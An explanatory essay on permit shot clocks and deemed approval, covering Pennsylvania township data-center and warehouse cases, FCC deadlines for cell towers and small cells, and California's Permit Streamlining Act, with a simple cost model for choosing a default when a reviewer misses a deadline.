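# Shot clocks, deemed approval and statutory deadlines on reviewers

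## What happens when a reviewer misses a deadline

A shot clock is a fixed time within which a reviewer must decide an application. The name comes from basketball, where a team has a set number of seconds to shoot. Governments have set shot clocks for reviews of building permits, cell towers, new chemicals, drug trials and mergers, and more recently AI. A clock also needs a default on lapse, which is the outcome if time runs out before the reviewer decides. The law then treats the application as approved under deemed approval, or as refused under deemed refusal, in which case the applicant can appeal.

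Muncy Township, in Lycoming County, Pennsylvania, missed such a deadline in the summer of 2026. On April 28 a local developer, Danko Holdings II LP/Fishlips LLC, applied to build a data center there as a conditional use, which zoning law allows only after a hearing. State law gave the township 60 days to hold the hearing, unless the developer agreed to more time. The township held no hearing and got no extension. In early July the head of its planning commission said he still hadn't seen the plans. Later that month the developer published a legal notice claiming that it now had approval, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Legal notice claims deemed approval for Muncy Township data center* (2026).

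In September residents, an environmental group and the township itself challenged the state's deemed-approval provisions in court, as the paper reported in *Appeal filed against 'deemed approval' of data center in Muncy Township* (2026). They argue that approval without a hearing denies residents due process and violates the environmental rights in Pennsylvania's constitution. A county judge has separately let a neighboring couple's appeal against this particular approval go ahead. The township's solicitor thinks the constitutional case could take around five years, according to the Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center's 'deemed approval' can move forward* (2026), so a rule meant to end delay may delay this developer much longer.

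### The parts of a clock

In Pennsylvania, the date the clock starts depends on the type of application. For a conditional use, the 60 days run from the day the township receives the application. For a subdivision or land development plan, the limit is 90 days. Junker and Jewart, two land-use lawyers in the state, explain that this period runs from the reviewing body's next regular meeting after filing. If that meeting is more than 30 days after filing, the count starts on the 30th day, so the maximum is 120 days from filing. State law sets no deadline for an ordinary zoning permit, though a local ordinance may.

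Many laws begin the review with a completeness check, in which the reviewer says whether the application contains everything required. New York's environmental permit statute, reproduced on FindLaw, gives the state's environmental department 15 days for this check. If the department mails nothing in that time, the application counts as complete. If something is missing, the department must list what, and each resubmission starts a new 15-day period. The check determines when the main clock starts. That was in dispute in Muncy, where some township officials maintained that the developer had never properly filed.

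Tolling pauses the clock. In New York, the clock stops while the department waits for a final environmental impact statement from another agency leading the environmental review. An extension adds time and usually requires the applicant's consent. Pennsylvania requires that consent in writing or on the record. In New York, either side can request an extension for good cause, but the other must agree.

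A reviewer that votes on a plan can still miss a deadline if it doesn't issue a written decision. In June 2022 the supervisors of Lowhill Township, also in Pennsylvania, voted 2–1 to approve a preliminary plan for a 312,120-square-foot warehouse. The minutes record the vote, but the township never issued the written decision that state law requires within 15 days. A year later it refused the final plan, citing unresolved engineering comments and a lack of public water, though two days after the developer filed, the township itself had cancelled the agreement to extend the water main. In *Core5 at Valley Commerce Center, LLC v. Lowhill Township*, Judge Wojcik (2025) held for the state's Commonwealth Court that, without a written decision, the preliminary plan was approved exactly as submitted, with no conditions. The court upheld an order approving the final plan because it was substantially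 the same as the preliminary one.

Lowhill lost another warehouse case in 2024 after voting to reject a plan. Its refusal letter cited recommendations from the planning commission and the engineer but named no defect in the plan, and the court treated the plan as approved. Junker and Jewart note, however, that if a board does supply proper findings, sending them late does not by itself produce a deemed approval.

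The last part is notice, where New York's rule differs most from Pennsylvania's. The department has 90 days to decide once an application is complete, or 60 days from receiving the complete hearing record if it held a public hearing. A missed deadline has no effect until the applicant sends the commissioner a notice of the failure by certified mail. If the department doesn't mail a decision within five working days of receiving the notice, the permit counts as granted, subject to the standard terms for permits of that type. The applicant can't get a permit this way before paying all fees, or if the state permit stands in for a federal hazardous-waste or air permit and the federal authorization doesn't allow it.

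This is a clever arrangement. A file may sit undecided because somebody lost track of it or is avoiding it, and the applicant usually can't tell which. The certified letter puts the file in front of a named official with a week to act, so letting the deadline pass after that is close to a choice. The extra step delays the applicant by a few days. The standard terms also preserve some of what Lowhill lost. In Muncy, the public notice came after the approval had taken effect, too late to prompt a hearing.

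### What the lapse can trigger

Deemed approval makes shot clocks effective by automatically approving a request when the reviewer misses the deadline. According to the Housing Affordability Institute's *Permit Shot Clock*, Minnesota applies this rule to many government actions, including land-use approvals, and a request is approved if the local government does not act within 60 days, or within a further 60 if the clock has been extended.

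New South Wales has the opposite rule. A council there commonly has 40 days to determine a development application, 60 for certain special categories and 90 for projects of state significance. After that, the applicant may treat the silence as a refusal and appeal to the Land and Environment Court. The court decides the application afresh on its planning merits, using the council's powers, and the parties must attempt conciliation. *Deemed Refusal After 40 Business Days* (Min, 2026) explains that the court does not consider whether the council was late or at fault. An appeal therefore gives the decision to a different reviewer, and no one can build until the application has been reviewed. The drawback is that the applicant has to go to court, often with expert reports.

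A missed deadline may instead give the applicant, or anyone else the delay harms, a right to sue. This is usually the case when Congress tells a federal agency to write a rule by a certain date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*, courts generally order the late agency to act promptly, though some judges first weigh the lateness against other factors. The order requires the agency to make a decision but doesn't guarantee that the decision will favor the person who sued. Agencies still miss deadlines despite the threat of a lawsuit. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) cites a government audit in which the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadline on 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act.

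A milder sanction is to make the reviewer refund fees. Florida's local governments must refund a share of the application fee when they fail to act on time, and the share depends on the stage at which they were late. In Texas, under House Bill 14 of 2023, an applicant can have a qualified outsider, such as a licensed engineer, review a development document once the city is 15 days late with it.

Finally, the reviewer may lose the authority to decide at all. Justice Antonin Scalia once argued, unsuccessfully, that an agency that misses a deadline for a rule can no longer issue it, as a text on Open Casebook recounts. Wu points out that this would be self-defeating, because an agency that never wanted to write the rule would escape the job by being late. The sanction makes more sense against a reviewer who values the power to decide. It applies to American states, which lose their say over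 the water quality of a federally licensed project if they don't act within a year.

### Why legislatures set deadlines, and what theory warns of

The case for permit clocks starts with the cost of delay. *Time's up*, an essay from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that a developer with a pending application pays interest on loans and holds idle land, while the agency bears little of that cost. If the agency never decides, the applicant also has no decision to appeal. Pennsylvania's courts give both reasons for their state's rule, and one judge, Michael Musmanno, described such inaction as "luxurious lolling while spiders of inattention spin webs of indifference over pending public problems."

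The standard work on deadlines for federal agencies is Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008). They argue that Congress delegates decisions to agencies because agencies know more, so it can seldom dictate what they decide, though it can dictate when. They found in data on federal deadlines that deadlines speed agencies up, but modestly. According to the figures Wu quotes from their article, the average action came about 386 days after its deadline, and the average significant action about 508 days after. Most of those deadlines had no automatic consequence if missed, so a deadline that ends in deemed approval may well speed agencies up more.

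Gersen and O'Connell also worried about side effects. When staff are limited, work on matters with deadlines takes time from matters without them. Agencies under a deadline more often issued interim final rules, which take effect before the public has had its usual chance to comment. Decisions made to meet a deadline may also be worse.

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) modelled that last worry mathematically in *The Downside of Deadlines*. In their model, a regulator watches evidence about a case build up. The evidence is a noisy signal of quality that sometimes drops suddenly when something bad happens, such as a patient in a drug trial falling seriously ill. At any moment she can approve, which is hard to undo, or wait and learn more. Her best policy is to approve as soon as the evidence rises above a threshold, which falls over time because she learns less from each further month of waiting.

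If a reviewer gets a reward for approving before a deadline, her threshold for approval drops, stays lower until the deadline, and then jumps back up. Good cases are approved sooner, which is what the legislature wanted. But some bad cases that would never have met the old threshold are approved too, so the chance of a wrongful approval rises or stays level as the reward grows. In the simulations, that chance barely changed over some ranges of reward and climbed steeply over others, and a legislature would have trouble knowing which range it was in. Approval dates can also become less predictable. The threshold is high again just after the deadline, so nothing passes for a while, and approvals cluster before the deadline and again well after it.

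The size of the effect depends heavily on the reward. With a deadline at 26 units of time, raising the reward from 0.5 to 10 cut the expected review time from 75.8 units to 11.4. An important limitation for permits is that the model's regulator earns the reward only by approving, whereas under most permit clocks a refusal also meets the deadline.

### What a pressed reviewer can do

A reviewer with too many files and a deadline approaching has six options. She can decide this application early by taking it ahead of the others. She can approve it without reading it, which appears in the statistics as an on-time decision. She can refuse it. She can ask for more information, and in New York, if she has not yet accepted the application as complete, this gives her another 15 days each time the applicant resubmits it. She can ask for an extension, which the applicant may decline, though an applicant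 who suspects that the alternative is a refusal is under pressure to agree. Or she can let the deadline pass, which can appeal to an elected board facing an angry audience because the project goes ahead without anyone having voted for it.

A defensive denial is a refusal issued mainly to stop a clock from running out, rather than because the reviewer judged the application bad. Even CEI, which favors shot clocks, warns of "denial by deadline" where the time allowed is too short for a technically complex project. Reviewers have a clear incentive to issue such denials wherever a missed deadline means approval and a refusal has no consequences for them. How often they do so is an empirical question, and housing permits are the natural place to study it. Pennsylvania requires written, specific reasons for a refusal, which weakens that incentive because a reviewer who has not read the plan will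 struggle to cite its defects. The second Lowhill case shows what happens when a township doesn't try to cite them.

### A test for choosing the default

Suppose the clock has expired on an application nobody has reviewed. Let p be the chance that the application is harmful, H the loss from approving a harmful one, and D the loss from blocking a good one. Letting it through costs pH on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)D. Approval is the better default only if

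pH < (1 − p)D.

Suppose p = 0.02 and D = $10,000, so one unreviewed application in fifty is harmful and a wrongly blocked applicant loses $10,000. Blocking then costs 0.98 × $10,000 = $9,800 per application. If a harmful approval does H = $100,000 of damage, approving costs 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 per application, and approval is clearly the better default. If H = $1 million, approving costs $20,000 and refusal is the better default. The two defaults cost the same at H = $490,000.

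Solving the same inequality for p shows that approval is better as long as p is below D/(D + H), which is about 9% when H is $100,000 and about 1% when H is $1 million. At $1 million, approval is better if one unread application in two hundred is harmful but worse if one in fifty is, and few agencies could say which rate is closer to their own.

The relevant p is the one for applications that lapse, which may be worse than average if reviewers get stuck on the difficult ones. H is smaller where someone can still stop the project after approval. D depends on what a blocked applicant can do next. Where the reviewer's silence leads to a prompt appeal on the merits, a good project is delayed by some months and incurs legal fees, but is rarely stopped altogether.

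Some objections to deemed approval fit neither H nor D. North Carolina's Senate has passed a bill under which a rezoning would count as approved if a local government missed a 90-day limit. Overcash, in *Rezoning should require a vote, not an expired clock*, accepts that default for a permit, which an applicant either qualifies for or doesn't. But a rezoning, he argues, is lawmaking by an elected board, and the bill leaves open who makes the law when no one votes. Santa Monica's council voted 6–1 to set a new deadline one step earlier, giving the city's planning commission 90 days to make its recommendations on zoning amendments, according to Hall (2026) in *Santa Monica Speeds Up Zoning Process With Planning Commission Deadline*.

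The test's larger omission is that it treats p and the reviewer's conduct as fixed, although the default changes both. In the $100,000 example, deemed approval saves $7,800 on each application that would otherwise have been blocked. But if the prospect of a lapse frightens the reviewer into refusing files she hasn't read, each of those refusals costs $9,800 on average. Some will block good projects that she would have read a month late and approved if there were no clock.

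Applicants also adapt. If weak projects have a decent chance of being approved unread, more people will submit them, and once p passes 9% the example's result reverses. An applicant may also benefit from keeping quiet. Muncy's solicitor claims that the data center developer's lawyer was still discussing "a path forward" with the zoning officer the day before the deemed-approval notice appeared in the newspaper. The solicitor said that another developer in the township, whose Bass Pro Shop had stalled, never claimed deemed approval and worked through the ordinary process. But the Sun-Gazette's *Muncy Township Solicitor working on legal challenge to data center tactic* (2026) adds that it took litigation to end that standoff.

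Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, uses two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform, to show how a default shifts bargaining in federal rulemaking. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards that would take effect automatically if the new consumer finance agency issued no rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders responded with data and detailed arguments, won some changes for small loans, and did not sue. For debit-card fees, Congress named no figure and left the cap to the Federal Reserve. The Fed proposed 12 cents a transaction and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. After years of litigation, a court struck the rule down in 2025, and an appeal is pending. Lipton advocates automatic defaults and chose both cases, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they prove it. The same mechanism applies to permits. A developer who gets the permit if the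 reviewer misses the deadline has little reason to hurry to supply a missing traffic study, but a developer in New South Wales, where a missed deadline means going to court, has a strong reason to send it.

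## Cell towers and small antennas: the FCC's shot clocks

Cities and counties decide where cell towers and antennas go in the United States, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal regulator of telephone, radio and cable, limits how long they may take. It sets separate shot clocks for new wireless sites and for equipment changes at existing ones. If a city misses the deadline for a new site, the company can sue. For an equipment change, the company gets its approval without suing if the city hasn't decided within 60 days. US telecommunications law calls this form of deemed approval "deemed granted".

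The wireless industry has wanted deemed approval for new sites since 2008. The FCC refused in 2009 and again in 2018, and in September 2025 it reopened the question.

### How one regulator came to run two clocks

Congress wrote the first rule in 1996. Section 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act leaves decisions about wireless sites to local governments but requires them to act "within a reasonable period of time", and to put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. A company harmed by a decision, or by a "failure to act", has 30 days to sue. Congress didn't say how long a reasonable period was, so a company still waiting for a decision couldn't tell when its 30 days began.

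In July 2008 CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to give cities 45 days to decide on a collocation (an antenna added to an existing tower or other structure) and 75 days to decide on any other application. It also asked that applications not decided in time be deemed approved or, failing that, that courts presume they should order approval. The FCC's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling To Clarify Provisions of Section 332(c)(7)(B)* (2009) set the limits at 90 and 150 days and rejected both remedies. Under that ruling, a city that misses the deadline is presumed to have failed to act, but it can try to persuade a judge that the application needed more time. If the judge isn't persuaded, the company doesn't automatically win its permit, because the judge reviews the record and chooses a remedy.

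The FCC's main reason was that the statute requires courts to hear these cases quickly, which seems to leave the remedy to them. It added that tower proposals vary too much for a single remedy. *Statement of Chairman Julius Genachowski* also argued that requiring a lawsuit did more to preserve state and local sovereignty.

The FCC had gone further with cable television. Under an order it adopted in 2006, if a local authority took too long to decide on a company's franchise application, the company received an interim franchise until the authority decided. A commissioner who had dissented from that order drew this contrast in a statement the FCC published with the 2009 ruling.

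The second clock began with a law that left cities much less to decide. Section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012 provides that a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change to an existing tower or base station that doesn't substantially alter its physical dimensions. The FCC's 2014 rules gave cities 60 days to act on these requests, after which a request is deemed approved. The difference in default makes sense because a city has to judge whether a new tower belongs at a site, but it only checks whether a change meets the definition and must approve it if it does.

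The FCC next set deadlines for small cells, which are compact antennas mounted on street lights and utility poles. Companies need many of them because, according to the FCC, signals in some of the higher frequency bands travel no more than a few thousand feet. The FCC's 2018 Small Cell Order gave cities 60 days to decide on a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. It also strengthened the applicant's case in court. A city that misses the deadline is presumed to have failed to act and to have prohibited wireless service, which the Act forbids, and the FCC expected courts to order the permit in all but extraordinary circumstances. According to the FCC's *Build America* (2025), which recounts this history, the agency thought in 2018 that "there may be merit" in deemed approval but that the new clocks should make it unnecessary.

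The rules now in force are as follows.

| Application | Time limit | Effect of a first notice that something is missing | If the city is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cell on an existing structure | 60 days | Sent by day 10, it resets the clock to zero | Company can sue |
| Small cell on a new structure | 90 days | Sent by day 10, it resets the clock to zero | Company can sue |
| Larger facility on an existing structure | 90 days | Sent by day 30, it pauses the clock | Company can sue |
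| Larger facility on a new structure | 150 days | Sent by day 30, it pauses the clock | Company can sue |
| Qualifying change to an existing wireless site | 60 days | Sent by day 30, it pauses the clock | Deemed approval |

### A small-cell application by date

Suppose a carrier applies on Monday, March 2, 2026, to put a small cell on an existing street light. If the city raises no objection, the 60th day is Friday, May 1. The rule, available on FindLaw, and the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2019) give the steps for an incomplete application.

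The city has until March 12, the tenth day, to tell the carrier that the application is materially incomplete. Its notice must identify each missing document and the local rule that requires it. If the city sends the notice on March 12 and the carrier answers on April 1, the clock restarts from zero that day.

The city then finds that one of the drawings it asked for is still missing. It has ten days to object again, and does so on April 10. This second notice can cover only items from the first one, and it pauses the clock without resetting it. The carrier sends the drawing on April 17 and the clock resumes, with the nine days from April 1 to April 10 still counted. The 60th day falls on a weekend, so the deadline moves to Monday, June 8.

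The 60-day clock has therefore taken 98 days, including 27 that the carrier spent finding documents. If the city hasn't decided by the end of June 8, the carrier has until July 8 to sue over the missed deadline. If the two sides had still been talking, they could have agreed to extend the clock, which would also have delayed the start of the 30 days for suing. The court must expedite the case, but the Act sets no deadline for a ruling, and the carrier can't put up the antenna until the court rules.

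The carrier may also file many small-cell applications at once. The city can't refuse the batch, and the deadline is the same as for a single application, so a city asked to approve antennas on fifty street lights has 60 days to decide.

Carriers and cities both distrusted the rule on incomplete applications from the start. The 2009 version gave cities 30 days to notify applicants that something was missing. The carrier MetroPCS warned that cities could stall by calling applications incomplete, RCR Wireless reported. Five associations on the cities' side asked the agency to suspend the ruling, or at least the part about the 30-day window, according to an order by the FCC (2010). In 2025 the agency was still asking how often cities request new items over several rounds, and how often they report a gap only when the clock has nearly run out.

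A city can also refuse an incomplete application without first sending a notice. In *Extenet v. City of Cambridge*, the Massachusetts city refused an application as incomplete on the last day of the clock, and the court found no violation of the clock's notice rules. The rule's wording helps explain this result. A city that sends no notice by the tenth day loses the chance to reset the clock, but the rule doesn't bar it from refusing the application over the missing document, and a refusal on day 60 meets the 60-day deadline.

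This is close to the worst outcome for the applicant, since it could have sent the document in the second week. Deemed approval wouldn't have helped, because a last-day refusal, whether defensive or sincere, stops the clock under either default. A better fix would be to bar cities from refusing an application over a gap they could have pointed out by day 10 but didn't.

### How a deemed approval takes effect

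The clock for existing sites covers requests to add, remove or replace transmission equipment. The city may ask only for documents that help it determine whether the request qualifies. If the city doesn't decide within 60 days, not counting any pauses, the law treats the request as granted. But the grant has no effect until the company writes to the city, after the deadline, to say that it is treating the request as granted. Either side can then go to court.

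Applicants for New York's environmental permits must also send a letter, but the department then has five working days to decide. Under the FCC's rule, the city gets no further time to decide, though the letter does inform officials of the approval before work begins.

More importantly, the city has to sue here to stop the company from building, whereas the carrier with the street light has to sue to be allowed to build. Lawsuits are expensive compared with one antenna or a small town's planning budget, so the side that has to sue will often decide not to, and in many disputes the default will in practice be the final decision.

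The two sides argue about whether a request qualifies. A request doesn't qualify if it exceeds set limits on added height or width or on equipment cabinets, or if it requires digging outside the current site. It also doesn't qualify if it would "defeat" the features that disguise the structure, or if it breaks certain conditions of the original permit. Suppose a city approved a tower disguised as a pine tree, on condition that it stay hidden behind a row of real trees, and the owner now wants to make it tall enough to show above them. In 2020 the FCC took the position that the disguise survives as long as a reasonable person would still find it effective. The condition about the trees can't block a height increase that the rules otherwise allow, since the owner could hardly replace mature trees with taller ones.

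In *League of California Cities v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the 2020 interpretation, including its account of when the 60 days begin. The court sent back the definition of disguise because the FCC had in effect changed its rules without first asking for public comment. The agency proposed the same definition again in September 2025, this time with a comment period.

These disputes slightly weaken the case for deemed approval here. The argument that the city loses nothing by its silence holds only for requests that qualify. If the city misses the deadline on a request that doesn't qualify, it must sue or lose an objection it was entitled to make.

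### What the courts have allowed

Local governments first challenged the FCC's authority to set the 2009 clocks, arguing that Congress had left it to the courts to decide what a reasonable time was. Arlington, Texas, took that argument to the Supreme Court and lost in 2013, six votes to three. The Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even when it concerns the scope of the agency's own power.

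In *Montgomery County v. FCC*, the Maryland county and its allies challenged deemed approval for existing sites. They argued that the remedy forced local governments to carry out a federal program, which the Tenth Amendment forbids. The Fourth Circuit rejected that argument in 2015 because an automatic approval requires no action from local officials.

Local governments and carriers both challenged the small-cell clocks in the Ninth Circuit case *City of Portland v. United States* (2020). Local governments argued that the FCC had relied on a limited survey of state laws and that most local governments couldn't meet the new deadlines. The court found the survey good enough and stressed that the clocks "only create presumptions", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). Carriers argued that the FCC should have adopted deemed approval. The court ruled that the agency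 had reasonably explained why it expected the shorter clocks to reduce delay without deemed approval. The ruling allows the FCC to refuse deemed approval for new sites but doesn't settle whether the agency could adopt it.

Two later Supreme Court decisions make it harder for the FCC to adopt a deemed-approval rule. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the deference on which the Arlington ruling rested, though it left earlier decisions standing. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) held that trial courts in private suits need not accept the FCC's reading of a statute. The second decision may also weaken the existing clocks, because a judge could now decide independently whether 60 days is a reasonable time. To defend a new rule, the FCC would have to convince judges that its reading of the 1996 law is the best one. Its own 2009 ruling, which found that Congress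 meant courts to choose the remedy, would count against it.

### The evidence on delay

Nearly all the numbers predate the shot clocks and come from companies that wanted the clocks. The full 2009 ruling, which the City of Arlington attached to its petition to the Supreme Court, collects them. CTIA reported that its members had more than 3,300 applications pending. About 760 had waited over a year, and more than 180 over three years. Almost 350 of the 760 were only to add antennas to existing towers.

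Sprint Nextel reported that reviews in several California communities typically took 28 to 36 months. Verizon Wireless reported that in Northern California 27 of 30 applications had taken more than six months, and six of those had taken more than two years. Its figures for the Washington, D.C., area are among the few that show a trend. A new tower there typically took six to nine months in 2003 and more than a year in 2008, while a collocation went from 15–30 days to more than 90. T-Mobile reported that review times rose from two months to nine in both Maryland and Florida.

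Local governments filed much less evidence, and it looks very different. Saint Paul, Minnesota, had averaged 13 days since 2000, and LaGrande, Oregon, had averaged 45 days over ten years. Cities with averages this short were the most likely to report them. Philadelphia complained that CTIA hadn't named the slow places, so nobody could check its claims. The FCC answered that any city could defend itself in court if a company sued, and it dismissed the local evidence as isolated anecdotes. But it also gave no weight to letters and an affidavit that CTIA had filed eight days before the ruling.

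CTIA's count also overstates how common delay was, because the longer an application takes, the more likely it is to be pending when the count is made. Suppose a region gets 100 applications a year, decides 99 of them within a month and takes three years to decide the other. On a typical day about eleven are pending, and two of those, or 18%, are more than a year old, although only 1% of applications ever take that long. In CTIA's count, the share was 23%. CTIA's own survey found that every carrier that responded had received some collocation approvals within 14 days. The record is weak evidence about the usual wait, but good evidence that some applications waited far too long. That was arguably enough to justify a shot clock, since it is aimed at the worst cases.

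There is very little evidence on whether the clocks worked. In 2009 Genachowski promised that the FCC would keep monitoring the process, but in 2025 the agency was asking the public whether its clocks had made permitting more efficient and reduced litigation. The FCC's *Build America* (2025) credits the 2018 reforms with helping to spur construction and cites CTIA counts showing that the number of small cells had grown by 110% since 2018 and the number of operating cell sites by 24%.

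Neither count measures how long a permit takes. Carriers were building their 5G networks in those years and would have put up many more small cells anyway. States were also passing their own small-cell laws, and West Virginia's, in 2019, was the 22nd. Isolating the effect of the federal clock would require filing and decision dates from the same cities before and after 2018, preferably compared with dates from cities where state law already set similar limits. The carriers must have those dates for their own applications, but neither they nor the FCC seems to have published them in that form.

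### Deemed approval reopened

In its September 2025 proposal on wireless sites, the FCC asks whether the clocks are preventing unreasonable delay and, if they aren't, on what legal basis it could adopt deemed approval. It suggests that a long delay might itself be an unlawful prohibition of service under section 332(c)(7). It also asks whether companies could bring missed deadlines to the FCC instead of a court under section 253 of the Act, which bars state and local rules that prohibit telecommunications service and requires the agency to preempt such rules.

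In June 2026 the FCC proposed a shot clock for wireline networks, such as fiber. A state or local government that doesn't process an application within 120 days would be presumed to have prohibited service under section 253 (FCC, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention deemed approval. Comments on the proposal in September left industry and local governments as far apart as before, according to Neenan (2026), in *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting*. On September 30 the FCC voted on environmental reviews for wireless construction, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*. There is no sign of a vote on the wireless shot clock, and the wireline clock was still pending on November 9, according to Neenan (2026), in *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting*.

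The industry's best argument is that a lawsuit is too slow to cure delay. CTIA argued in 2008 that by the time a company wins, it has already lost the chance to build within a reasonable time, which the law promised. T-Mobile, for example, wanted to add an antenna to a tower in LaGrange, New York, that was designed to hold several carriers' equipment, without making the tower taller. The town delayed for five years and then refused, and in 2009 a federal judge ordered it to issue the approvals within 90 days. Few companies would go through that to put one small antenna on a street light. Local governments reply that Congress deliberately chose the courts and told them to move quickly, and that a judge can weigh the facts of a particular site, while automatic approval at a deadline ignores them. The 2018 presumptions should also make small-cell cases easier to win. Nobody seems to have measured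 how quickly companies win such cases.

Local governments warn that deemed approval would reward bad applications. Fairfax County, Virginia, and others told the FCC in 2008 that a company could file an incomplete application and put off correcting it until the time ran out. The rules on incomplete applications largely prevent this, since a city that checks the file within ten days can stop the clock. They protect a city with a permit office better than a place like Muncy Township, which let 60 days pass on a data center application.

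Safety is the harder objection. Stokes County, North Carolina, pointed out that once an application counts as granted, local officials have no say over the site, even if it is dangerous and they would have required changes. CTIA replied that failing to act in time is already illegal, so an automatic grant is a fitting consequence. That might justify penalizing the city, but the people who live next to the pole would bear part of the penalty. Sprint Nextel cited a milder model, the interim franchise from the cable order, though it was arguing only for the presumption that courts should order approval. An interim permit would work much better for an antenna on a street light, which a crew can take down, than for a new 150-foot tower.

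Cities in California argued that negotiating with carriers took time but had produced better designs. In 2009 the FCC responded by allowing twice as long as CTIA had asked for and letting the parties agree on extensions. Deemed approval would make those extensions harder to get, because a carrier that agreed to wait would give up the automatic permit it would otherwise receive when the clock ran out.

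Congress could settle the question of the FCC's authority by writing deemed approval into law, as H.R. 2289, the American Broadband Deployment Act, would do. The bill would keep the 60- and 90-day limits for small cells, set limits of 90 or 150 days for wireline requests, and treat a request as granted when the reviewer misses the deadline. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill to a Narrower Senate* (2026), a House committee approved the bill 26 to 24 in December 2025. The Rules Committee scheduled a meeting on it for April 20, 2026, but postponed the meeting after local governments lobbied against the bill, which hasn't advanced since. The League of Minnesota Cities reported that critics objected to letting construction start on the basis of a missed deadline.

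On November 19 the Senate passed a different permitting bill, 62 to 33. Its broadband provision would exempt some federally funded wireline projects from federal environmental review. Two published summaries of the bill mention no deadlines for local governments. H.R. 2289 expires with the current Congress in early January, when its sponsor, Buddy Carter of Georgia, leaves the House.

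## Housing and land-use permits in California, Texas and Minnesota

Since 1977, California's Permit Streamlining Act has treated a development project as approved if the city or county misses its deadline, a rule the wireless industry still wants for new antenna sites. Texas applies a similar rule to subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots, and Minnesota applies one to most zoning requests. If deemed approval leads to defensive denials by officials, the effect should appear in these states. But California's rule was very hard to use until 2025, because the clock started late and the approval depended on a public notice that cities often hadn't given.

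### When California's clock starts

California cities have 30 days to check whether an application is complete. A city that finds gaps must list all of them, can ask only for items on its published checklist, and can't add new ones in later rounds. Each resubmission starts another 30 days. If the city misses that deadline, the application counts as complete.

The main clock usually starts later still. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires cities to study the environmental effects of many projects before approving them, and the deadline for a decision runs from the end of that study. Otherwise a project could win approval before anyone had finished examining its effects. These were the main limits after the California Legislature's *AB-130 Housing* (2025), a budget bill that took effect in June 2025:

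| Type of review | Time limit | Clock starts when the city |
|---|---|---|
| Full environmental report, most projects | 180 days | Certifies the report |
| Full environmental report, housing | 90 days | Certifies the report |
| Negative declaration (no significant effect expected) | 60 days | Adopts the declaration |
| Exempt from CEQA | 60 days | Determines that the project is exempt |
| No discretion involved, only fixed standards | 60 days | Receives a complete application |

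The legislature amended the same section again that October, in the California Legislature's *SB-158 Land use* (2025).

State guidelines allow 180 days for a negative declaration and a year for a full report, both counted from a complete application. An apartment building can therefore wait 30 + 180 + 60 = 270 days if it needs a negative declaration, or 30 + 365 + 90 = 485 days if it needs a full report, without the city missing any deadline. Other agencies whose permits the project needs then have their own deadlines. AB 130 shortened the wait for many projects by exempting a class of housing from CEQA and giving cities 30 days to decide once some preliminary steps are complete.

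Cities also have more discretion in the completeness check than the checklist rule suggests. In *Old Golden Oaks v. County of Amador* (2025), an appeals court held that the county broke the law by demanding items that weren't on its checklist. But the court also let the county treat an application as incomplete until it had the information it needed for CEQA, according to Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Appellate Decision Provides Guidance on Permit Streamlining Act Submittal Checklists* (2025). This exception is large because environmental questions are the hardest to list in advance.

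### The public-notice condition

In *Horn v. County of Ventura* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that neighbors have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before a local government approves a project that would substantially affect their property. Ventura County had posted environmental documents in public buildings and mailed notices to people who asked for them, but the court held that this wasn't enough. Deemed approval can conflict with that ruling, because a city can miss the deadline by never scheduling a hearing, and the project is then approved without one.

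In *Palmer v. City of Ojai* (1986), a California appeals court held that a city couldn't escape a deemed approval by pointing to its own failure to give public notice, as Abbott & Kindermann's *Take Notice* (2006) recounts. The legislature responded in 1987 by allowing deemed approval only if the public notice required by law had gone out. If the city hadn't sent the notice, the applicant could send one stating that the project would be approved unless the city acted within 60 days.

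A city that lost track of an application could still refuse the project, because it had also failed to give notice. If the applicant gave notice instead, the city got another 60 days, enough time to hold a hearing and refuse the project. The applicant could also ask a court to order the notice or the hearing, but that too led only to a decision. *Reducing Red Tape*, by the law firm Cox Castle, describes the applicant's notice as uncertain, cumbersome and "rarely used".

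Courts then disagreed about what the notice had to contain. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo*, Justice Jones (2006) rejected a claim of deemed approval for two houses. The court read the statute to require a notice warning the public that the project might be approved by default, which the county's notice didn't do. In 2021 another appeals court refused to follow that decision in a dispute between the state's Coastal Commission and residents of a mobile-home park who had remodeled without permits. The court held that an ordinary hearing notice was enough, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Notice Need Not State Permit Will Be Deemed Approved*, and the residents kept their remodeled homes.

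AB 130 removed the notice condition in 2025, so a project is now approved automatically if the city misses the deadline. Along the coast, however, many local permits can still be appealed to the Coastal Commission, and the Permit Streamlining Act's deadlines don't apply to those appeals. In *AB 130 and Coastal Commission Appeals When Projects Are Deemed Approved* (2025), a memo to local planning directors, Huckelbridge reminds them to notify the commission within seven days of determining that a permit has been deemed approved, so that the appeal period can begin.

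The legislature was right to remove the condition, but it should have kept the applicant's warning, which let neighbors know what was about to happen and brought the file to an official's attention. The problem with the warning was the 60-day wait that followed. New York's environmental permits show that five working days can be enough.

### A house in Santa Barbara

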